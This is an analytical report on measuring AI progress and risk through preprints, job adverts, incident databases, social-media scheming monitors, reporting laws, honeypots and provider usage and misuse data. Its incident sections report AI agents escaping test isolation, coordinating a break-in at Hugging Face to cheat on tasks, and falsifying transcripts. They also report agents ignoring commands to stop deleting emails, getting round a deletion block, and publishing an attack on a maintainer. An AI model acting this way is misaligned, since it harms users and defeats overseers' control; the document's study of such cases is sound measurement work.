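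One remedy is to count the organisations that publish on a topic instead of the papers. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would then add only one to the count. A single prolific source could no longer inflate the series, which would still rise when many groups take up a topic. But this count leaves out how much each organisation publishes, so it makes sense to keep both counts and investigate when they diverge.

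### When developers stop publishing

Publishing a method gives it away, so developers have more reason to keep a method private the more valuable it is. They also have reason to withhold results that could help someone cause harm. The number of papers can therefore fall as research speeds up. If a company produces 100 results a year and publishes 60% of them, outsiders see 60 papers. If it then produces 200 and publishes 20%, they see 40.

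Frontier developers have become more secretive in some respects. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the main stage of training, although EU law now requires some disclosure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

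Secrecy delayed publication of the method behind the biggest recent turning point in the field. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of a comparable method in January 2025, so anyone waiting for a paper would have learned about the method some four months after o1 went on sale. Papers on getting models to write out their reasoning had been appearing since at least 2022, so preprints gave early notice of the topic, but not of when it would produce a jump in capability.

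A halt in publishing on a subject can also be a signal. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. He was right, but the inference was unusually easy because fission was a well-defined subject and its leading researchers had been publishing on it until shortly before.

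An AI company might publish fewer papers because its researchers have left or moved to products. Secrecy is a more likely explanation if the company's research staff and computing power are still growing and its papers have stopped in only some areas. Developers may also keep publishing results that advertise a model while withholding the method behind it. For example, the 722 manuscripts contained a great deal of mathematics from a model that OpenAI had not released. A count that combines such papers with papers on training methods could rise even as the papers on training methods, which are more informative, disappear.

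### Lead times compared with publication lags

Adverts and preprints both have short publication lags. How much notice they give depends mainly on what happens before them and after them.

| Trace | Publication lag | Possible lead | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts for a new kind of work | About a day | Months before a product or data centre | Noticing a change of direction |
| Staff totals | Weeks to a year | Little or none | Checking what adverts suggest |
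| Number of preprints | A few days after submission | Uncertain, and often negative | Tracking how much researchers write |
| First papers on a method | A few days after submission | From a year or more to less than zero | Spotting a new topic |

If a company takes three months to fill a post, the recruit needs three more to become productive, and the project takes another six, the job advert leads the result by a year, and a one-day lag hardly matters. But the company may cancel the project before it produces a result, which would make the advert a false alarm.

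Job adverts aren't always the first public sign that a company is expanding. In LinkUp's *This Week in Jobs Data*, openings at the genetics company 23andMe had fallen 96% from their peak by the time it filed for bankruptcy, but OpenAI's hiring surge followed a $40 billion funding round that was already public. Openings at 23andMe had also closely tracked its share price, so the adverts may have added little for anyone watching the shares.

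Headcount figures arrive later than job postings. Anthropic's figure for 30 September appeared in the press by 11 November, up to six weeks later, and the company had to disclose it because it was selling shares. Companies listed in the United States have to report headcount only once a year. Epoch AI finds that staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are less recent than their revenue figures.

A preprint appears soon after submission, but the research may be months old by then. Academic researchers get credit for being first, which encourages them to publish early, so preprints remain useful for following ideas that start in universities. One practical approach is to count the independent groups publishing on a narrow topic, such as getting AI agents to plan laboratory experiments, and ask a specialist to read the papers when the count rises. The same specialist could follow frontier developers'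 job adverts for that expertise. If the adverts appear and the companies' own papers on the topic stop, it would be worth asking those companies what they are working on.

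## AI incident databases

AI incident databases record cases in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so. They come closer to what most people mean by AI risk than job adverts or preprints do. But they contain only the cases that somebody noticed and wrote about, so the count can rise even if AI has not become more dangerous.

### The main collections

Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a nonprofit runs, read news stories, court filings and other public documents, and write one record for each event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. An event doesn't qualify if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors add later lawsuits or articles about the same event to the existing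 record.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has automated its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The page gives the average number of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, which makes the counts harder to use as a time series.

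The AIAAIC repository covers "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation, so a public dispute about a system can qualify even if nobody was harmed. May, Krüger and Leich (2024) surveyed 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023 using AIAAIC, AIID and two other collections.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses language models to classify AIID's reports in five ways (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The classifications are useful for separating kinds of harm. Because the tracker adds no cases of its own, a rise in both AIID and the tracker is only one piece of evidence.

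| Collection | Source of entries | What qualifies | Unit of count | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public documents, mostly news | Alleged harm or near harm | An event, as an editor defines it | Days to years |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Actual or plausible harm | A group of articles about one event | Usually one to four days |
| AIAAIC | Mostly media reports | Harm or controversy | An incident or dispute | Varies |
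| MIT tracker | AIID's reports | As for AIID | As for AIID | Longer than AIID's |

In November 2026 the OECD monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, while the newest record on the AI Incident Database home page was number 1828. The OECD's total is about ten times as large partly because it includes events that only might have caused harm, and partly because software can process far more news than a few editors can. The gap therefore doesn't show that the OECD has recorded ten times as much harm.

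### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, the OECD monitor classified an advisory about possible AI-related cyberattacks as a hazard because no bank accounts had been affected.

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, AIID's editors don't usually count it, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended.

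These differences affect the totals. Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. AIID would count this as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would probably be a hazard, since the customer lost nothing. An analyst who compared only "incidents" would therefore count such cases in AIID's total but probably not in the OECD's.

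A database also needs a fixed threshold for near misses, or the count will rise whenever editors start accepting less serious cases. The Aviation Safety Network, which catalogues air accidents, accepts near collisions only if they are in the two most severe categories of an official scale. AIID's guide has no comparable scale for near misses and leaves more to editors' judgement.

### What makes a count rise

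Globaia cites Stanford's AI Index for AIID's growth from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025. It's tempting to conclude that AI became several times more dangerous, but a count of incidents is the product of four factors:

reports = use × harm rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Here "reports" means incidents that reach the database. The harm rate is the share of uses that cause harm. The detection rate is the share of those harms that somebody notices and connects with AI, and the reporting rate is the share of detected harms that reach the database.

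The invented figures below show how reports can treble while the harm rate stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million | ×2 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 | ×2 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 25% | ×1.25 |
| Reporting rate | 25% | 30% | ×1.2 |
| Reports | 50 | 150 | ×3 |

Usage doubles, and detection and reporting together rise by half (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5). Better detection and reporting inflate the total, as they did in the earlier count of complaints about cloned voices, but part of this rise is real because twice as many harmful events happened.

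Dividing the number of reports by the number of uses corrects for changes in use. In the example, reports per 10 million uses still rise from 50 to 75, entirely because of better detection and reporting. The detection and reporting rates are the hardest factors to measure, and they can fall as AI improves. A very convincing fake voice is less likely to make its victim suspicious, so better voice-cloning software could reduce the number of fraud reports.

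### News coverage, languages and duplicates

AIID and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on the press. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both would happen if, for example, incident stories doubled while AI news as a whole tripled, which would cut the share by a third. Neither trend shows whether harm has increased.

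Media interest in particular subjects also varies over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage is rising for some, declining for others, and intermittent for the rest. A burst of stories about one type of harm may follow a court case or an election without any change in how often the harm occurs.

Language can have an even larger effect. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 records that editors added between May and July 2026. At least 15 are about Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. They include 14 of the 25 records in the roundup's category for political influence operations. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and then searched local coverage for earlier cases. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm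 occurs.

The search changed the overall trend too. The 148 new records were 36% more than the 109 Atherton counted for the previous three months. Without the 15 Kosovo records, the increase would have been 22%. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the earlier batch also involved deliberate searches of Balkan news sources.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for the automated monitor. Its software adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit a year later and a trial the year after could therefore produce three entries. Serious cases tend to have longer aftermaths, so duplication probably makes the collection look more severe as well as larger.

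### Late entries

Incidents can take anywhere from days to years to reach a database. AIID recorded the 9 November 2026 crash of a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, within about a week. Around the same time, it added a Taiwanese romance scam that began in 2022 and for which prosecutors indicted 57 people in September. Only about a third of the first 122 records in the May–July batch concern events from those three months.

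A chart of incidents by the date they happened will nearly always show too few for recent months, because some have not been added yet. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database's figures for past years keep changing. Plotting incidents by the date editors added them avoids this problem, but the chart then mostly shows what editors were working on.

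Epidemiologists and insurers correct for similar delays by working out how complete past counts were at the same age. Suppose that in earlier years AIID had recorded 40% of a month's eventual incidents after one month and 65% after three. The formula is:

estimated final count = count so far ÷ share normally recorded by that age

If September has 26 incidents after three months and November has 16 after one, November's raw count is 38% lower. The corrected estimate is 40 for both months (26 ÷ 0.65 and 16 ÷ 0.4), so there is no sign of a fall.

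The estimate for November is much less certain. Chance variation in a count of 16 gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 26, which becomes 23 to 65 after the correction. The method also assumes that delays follow the same pattern as before. If AIID hired more editors and recorded incidents sooner, dividing by 40% would overstate November's total. A search like the one for Kosovo would cause the opposite error by adding old cases that the formula doesn't account for.

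An analyst needs earlier versions of the data to calculate the usual shares. Anyone can download the complete AI Incident Database (AIID), so it's easy to save a copy every month.

### How many incidents was the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

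METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives figures that support very different counts of the same event.

| Unit | Count | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated break-in | 1 | How often do agents break into outside companies? |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | How common was the behaviour among agents? |
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 | How badly did isolation fail? |
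| Messages and files | More than 70,000 | How much did the agents communicate? |

AIID's guide favours creating few incident records. Editors can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, and may give part of it a separate record if that part has its own useful date, victim or consequence. They shouldn't add records merely to reflect every post or target. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore be one incident. An editor could reasonably create a second record for the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which METR's investigation left out because it fell outside the agreed scope.

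Counting this event as one incident is sensible for measuring how often such break-ins happen. Counting it as 700 would make it almost twice as large as AIID's total for 2025. The agents also shared ideas and assigned one another tasks, so they weren't acting independently, and 700 participants provide much less statistical evidence than 700 separate break-ins would.

But counting a break-in as one incident doesn't show its scale. If the next one involved 7,000 agents, the count would again rise by one. The best solution is to keep counting events and record the number of agents, the number of victims and the severity for each. A rate also needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 2.3% of them joined the attack, whereas dividing one incident by 30,000 agents would give a meaningless figure.

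A single entry in the OECD monitor can cover hundreds of cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry about a study of nearly 700 cases. Five months later, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covered more than 300 further cases in another entry. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a separate episode that a database could count as one incident or 18,000, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board.

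AIID normally excludes failures that stay inside a test, so it can miss the lead-up to an incident like the break-in. The agents began using their main message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. AIID would probably have had nothing to record in between.

### Apparent scheming on social media

The nearly 700 cases in the OECD entry came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers wanted a faster source than news reports. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts in which AI seemed to be "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also included related behaviour that was either covert or in conflict with those wishes, but not both.

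The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

Most of the 698 incidents were minor or poorly documented. 516 scored 5, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer who maintained the library rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

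Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Growing discussion of AI therefore can't easily explain the whole increase.

This comparison adjusts for the number of posts but not for how much people used agents. Several new agents and agent tools came out during those months. The share of posts with credible evidence roughly trebled, which could have happened without any change in the harm rate if people gave agents three times as much work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could account for the rise. They also found it hard to distinguish scheming from ordinary mistakes, such as misunderstanding an instruction.

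The scoring also raises doubt about the total. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers chose those posts to include many clear examples, while only about 0.5% of the filtered posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly counted 0.2% of the 183,420 posts as incidents, it would add about 367 false ones. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that small. The growth figure is less vulnerable because, at a constant error rate, false incidents would grow only as fast as the number of posts.

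The think tank now uses the method for regular monitoring. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. July's figure was slightly below the 319 in the last month of the original study, though The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) presents the pace as a record. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, so much of the July increase was a recovery from an unusually low June count.

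The monitor still depends on people noticing a problem and posting about it on X. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, so the monitor should be better at detecting a new fault in coding agents than harm to patients or schoolchildren.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that AIID contained only a small fraction of their incidents. The overlap between two lists can help estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. The first list contains 20% of the second list's incidents, so if it contains the same share of all incidents, there are about 1,000. This assumes that appearing in one list makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Famous cases tend to be in both, so the true total would probably be higher.

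### Legal duties to report

Laws can raise the reporting rate by requiring companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power, and the European Union's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for powerful general-purpose models and for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring.

| | California's SB 53 | EU: most powerful general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
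|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | State Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office | National authority |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code specifies 2 to 15 days by type of harm | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for major disruption of infrastructure |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 | Originally 2 August 2026 |

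In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An analyst using these reports should check which timetable applies to each type of system.

The laws also define incidents differently. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the EU's definition, which includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's definition is narrower. Its provisions on stolen models and loss of control require death or injury. Another provision covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially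 greater risk of catastrophe.

It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in meets California's definition. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But nobody was injured, and lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A count of legal reports might therefore leave out one of the best-documented loss-of-control incidents so far.

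A 15-day deadline could make these reports a useful nowcast for the authorities. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider even the EU's deadlines too slow for an emergency, when officials may need information within hours or minutes. The public will wait much longer, because California's law requires only an annual summary with identifying details removed, starting in January 2027. If the summary covers the previous calendar year, the public won't see a January incident in it for about a year.

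### Lessons from aviation and medicine

The main lesson from aviation is to protect people who report incidents. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. This encourages people to describe mistakes that inspectors would not have found.

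AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet. METR said it was aware, when writing about the Hugging Face attack, that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. Companies may have a lot to report. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios on OpenAI and Anthropic examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Such company records need to be treated separately, however. A confidential reporting scheme would let researchers see many more cases, but its launch would cause a jump in reports, so analysts should start a new data series at that point.

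Drug regulators have a way to use reports when nobody knows the rate of use. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients and doctors report suspected side effects of drugs. Regulators don't know how many side effects go unreported, so they compare reports with one another. They calculate the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction divided by the same share for all other drugs.

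The method would suit AI agents well. Suppose a database has 200 reports about one coding agent, 30 of which mention deleted data, and 1,200 reports about other agents, 60 of which do. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio is 3. If the agent has ten times as many users as its rivals, both the 30 and the 200 rise in proportion, and the ratio doesn't change. General publicity about the agent mostly cancels out in the same way.

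A ratio of 3 would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the agent is more dangerous, because a widely shared story about it deleting someone's files could prompt other users to report the same problem. A fault that every agent shares also wouldn't show up in the ratio.

### Can incidents lead?

Minor incidents can be a leading indicator of serious ones if both have the same cause, even though an incident database records only events that have already happened.

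*Scheming in the wild* describes an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop, and another that was blocked from deleting files and found a different way to do it. Losing emails is a fairly small harm, but if similar agents controlled industrial equipment, the same tendency to ignore restrictions could kill someone. A rise in these minor incidents, relative to use, would be a reason to delay giving agents such control.

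The relationship is easiest to express for near misses:

expected serious incidents = near misses × chance that the last defence fails

If outside intervention fails once in 100 times, 50 near misses a year imply a serious incident about every two years, and 200 imply two a year. The near-miss count can therefore provide warning before a serious incident happens. This works only while the failure rate stays about the same, and that rate could rise sharply if companies stopped having people check what agents do.

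A low count of minor incidents can be falsely reassuring if serious incidents have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. BP had been closely tracking its rate of personal injuries, such as slips and falls, which was improving. But the explosion resulted from failures in how the refinery handled dangerous materials, which injury rates revealed very little about. Similarly, fewer fake-video scams would be no evidence that a model can't help someone make a pathogen.

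Investigators can check directly whether minor and serious incidents share causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases to find the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. If several minor incidents turned out to have the same cause as a serious one, it would make sense to track such incidents as a warning. METR's report mentions incidents during training that preceded the Hugging Face attack, though its investigation did not cover them. A single sequence identified afterwards is only weak evidence that minor incidents usually precede serious ones.

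### Sensors that don't need reporters

Security researchers can measure some harmful activity without waiting for a victim to report it. They set up decoy servers, often called honeypots, that look like real targets but have no legitimate users. Almost any attempt to use one is therefore suspicious, and the server logs it automatically. The detection and reporting rates for attacks on the decoys are both close to 100%.

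Decoys are especially useful just after developers announce a flaw in widely used software. If attackers break into a deliberately vulnerable decoy a few days later, researchers know that the flaw can be exploited in practice, while a database built from victims' reports might still have no record of an attack. A break-in at a decoy doesn't mean that widespread attacks will follow.

With enough decoys, researchers can estimate the share of servers under attack. If they place 1,000 decoys at random among similar servers and attackers reach 20 in a day, about 2% of those servers are probably under attack, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. The estimate will be too low if attackers learn to recognise decoys. It will also leave out targeted attacks, because a spy who wants one company's secrets has no reason to try a random server.

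An ordinary decoy server doesn't show whether AI carried out an attack. To find out, the research group Palisade Research has tried hiding instructions in the server's text that a language model might obey but a conventional hacking program would ignore. A very fast response to such an instruction suggests an AI agent. This method can miss agents that recognise the trick, and it can't detect people who use AI only to plan an attack.

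Even when an incident is confirmed to involve an AI agent, the agent may not belong to a criminal. AIID record 1828 concerns agents that tried to exploit Epoch AI's website in late October 2026. A company that tests AI systems for safety was running them.

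## API usage and misuse reports from AI providers

AI providers can see far more misuse than incident databases record, because they process every request to the models they host. Some publish usage figures for these models and reports on customers they have caught misusing them. The usage figures are sometimes only a day old, but there are few good figures on misuse.

Many requests to AI models arrive through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send work to another. For instance, a company can sort its customers' emails with a program that sends each one to a model's API and receives an answer. The company pays by the token. Someone typing into ChatGPT reaches the same kind of model through an app.

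### Where usage figures come from

The most frequently updated public source is OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies through a single API. It publishes how many tokens each model has processed, counting both the text customers send and the text the model produces. The ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* together processed about 138 trillion tokens in one week in early November 2026.

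| Date | Tokens per week | Models included |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 2 trillion | All |
| Late 2025 | About 7 trillion | All |
| May 2026 | About 29 trillion | All |
| Early November 2026 | About 138 trillion | Top ten only |

The two May figures are annual rates divided by 52. The rates come from *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter. The late-2025 figure comes from XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI*.

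OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. OpenRouter keeps only a fraction of what its customers spend. If it kept 5%, customers would be spending about $2.8 billion a year through it, compared with the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached by that month. Large customers usually buy directly from a developer or a cloud company, so OpenRouter doesn't count their tokens.

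In *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) call the platform representative because of its global scale. But a large global platform can still have atypical users. Developers who pay for easy switching between models probably switch more, and care more about price, than a bank with a three-year contract.

The Anthropic Economic Index studies what people do with Claude. Anthropic (2026) based the March edition on one week in February and published it about six weeks later. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations every day, and the results show that a single week could be misleading. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The share of personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. But Anthropic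 doesn't publish the data daily. In mid-November, its public dashboard still gave 26 June as the date of its last update.

OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), reported that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July of that year, or about 26 each. It covered consumer accounts, not business accounts or the API.

| Source | What it measures | Main gaps | New data |
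|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens and requests, by model | Direct purchases, requests that customers keep private | Daily |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Purposes and outputs of Claude use, mostly as shares | Other companies' models | Every few months |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Messages and their purposes | Business accounts, the API | One-off |
| Company revenue | What all customers pay | Free use | Irregular, or quarterly for listed companies |

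Revenue covers more paid use than any other indicator, including the large contracts that bypass routers. But it depends on prices, so price cuts can hide growth in use.

### Why tokens are an unstable unit

Token counts are an unreliable measure of AI use because some tasks take far more tokens than others. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. One app therefore added about as much to the total as 15 explanations.

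Reasoning models widen these differences. Aubakirova and colleagues count a model's internal reasoning as output, so a 200-token answer preceded by 2,000 tokens of reasoning counts as 11 times as much output as the answer alone. XAGI Labs reports that reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from zero to more than half.

Agents have an even larger effect, because an agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history. After 20 steps, the agent has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens, although the history is only 20,000 tokens long. After 40 steps, it would have sent 820,000, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the count unless the agent shortens its history.

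Free offers also inflate token counts. Two of the ten most used models in OpenRouter's data for early September 2026 were free versions, and they accounted for about 9% of the top ten's tokens. In November, a free preview of Baidu's ERNIE processed 1.42 trillion tokens in its first week on the list, while Claude Fable 5.2, which was also new but not free, processed 0.75 trillion.

Counting requests instead of tokens can reverse a ranking. In early November, Tencent received 2.3% of OpenRouter's text requests and OpenAI 19.3%, yet Tencent's Hy4 model processed more than twice as many tokens as OpenAI's most-used model. Request and prompt counts also depend on which product people use. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, its coding agent, took a single prompt. If writers moved from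 chat to the agent, the number of prompts would fall sharply even if they produced just as many posts.

Revenue is no more stable as an indicator. Asplund reports that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March 2026 while its revenue per token fell by about 60%, which implies that total revenue rose by less than 20%. But Asplund also estimates that revenue grew 29% a month over four months, which would nearly triple it. The figures probably cover different periods, and an analyst would need the underlying series before relying on any of them.

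### Adoption, capability and exposure to misuse

People draw at least three conclusions from rising usage: that more people have adopted AI, that AI has become more capable, and that there are more opportunities to misuse it.

Usage data support conclusions about adoption fairly well if the analyst counts users as well as tokens. According to Menlo Ventures, OpenRouter's annual token rate rose 15-fold in the year to May 2026, while its number of developers roughly tripled, from 2.5 million to 8 million. The average developer was therefore using almost five times as many tokens, so much of the growth came from heavier use rather than wider adoption. A router can also lose customers because they have grown large enough to buy directly.

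API usage is much weaker evidence of capability than of adoption. In early November, one inexpensive DeepSeek model processed 58 trillion tokens in a week, 77 times as many as Claude Fable 5.2, which was among the strongest models on sale. Fable may have been available for only part of that week, but no plausible adjustment for this would close the gap. People choose a cheap model that is good enough for the job, and unreleased models have no public usage.

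Like GPU rents, usage tends to respond to capability rather than precede it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that jumps in the use of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, coincided with major releases such as DeepSeek V3. Tracking token counts would therefore have revealed the new model no sooner than reading its announcement.

Data on what people use AI for may be more informative than data on how much they use it. METR has been using Anthropic's data to compare how long coding tasks took with different Claude models with how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. Time saved is closer to a direct measure of capability than usage volume is, but calculating it relies on Claude's own estimates of how long people would have needed. METR has checked these estimates against known completion times from one earlier study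 and found a correlation.

Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions to study how researchers use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results. A rise in research use could therefore affect the pace of science less than the number of sessions suggests.

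Growing use creates more opportunities for misuse, but analysts can't infer from it how many people misuse the models, because the share of users who do so may also change. Usage data do provide the denominator needed to convert incident counts into rates.

The denominator of a misuse rate should match the misuse in question. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. If only 20% of ordinary accounts used Claude Code, its users would be 16 times as likely as other customers to be in that group ((0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.2/0.8)), but if 80% did, they would be no more likely. The 80% figure may also overstate Claude Code's share of misuse, because the study chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and agents may leave more detail behind.

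### How providers find misuse

Providers start with classifiers, which are programs that score conversations for signs of prohibited use. Classifiers take little enough compute to run on nearly all conversations, but they are built to detect kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, partly to find misuse it wasn't already detecting. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance a person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. The system then groups the answers, and the researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a press article about the team behind the tool, describes how Clio exposed a network of bots that Anthropic's safety classifiers had missed. The bots were using the free version of Claude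 to write spam for search engines.

The privacy protection that makes Clio acceptable also limits its use for tracking rare misuse. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that the aim is for every group to represent at least 1,000 people. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a kind of misuse that occurs in 0.01% of them would appear about 25 times, so under that rule it would be merged into a broader category. The results also depend on how the researcher words the question, and errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations behind a category.

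Human investigators take over once there is a lead. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists their sources as detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The investigators work out what the customer was doing, try to identify the customer, and ban the accounts.

### Threat reports

Providers publish some of these investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, suspected Russian spies had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rewrite it until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

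Anthropic states that the cases in its misuse reports "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. They therefore can't show how common misuse is, but they can give early warning of a new technique. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. Ten months later, it reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this approach. A reader who took the 2025 case seriously had several months to prepare. But other novel techniques may never have spread, and nobody has published a count of those.

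The number of cases in a report doesn't indicate the amount of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies, on subjects such as romance scams and covert propaganda, while its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, has two. The count dropped because OpenAI wrote up fewer cases, on a narrower subject, not because misuse of ChatGPT fell by three-quarters.

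In a January 2025 threat report, Google said that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use of its Gemini models by the influence operations it had identified. This figure covers only operations Google detected, so it would change if Google became better at detecting Russian ones.

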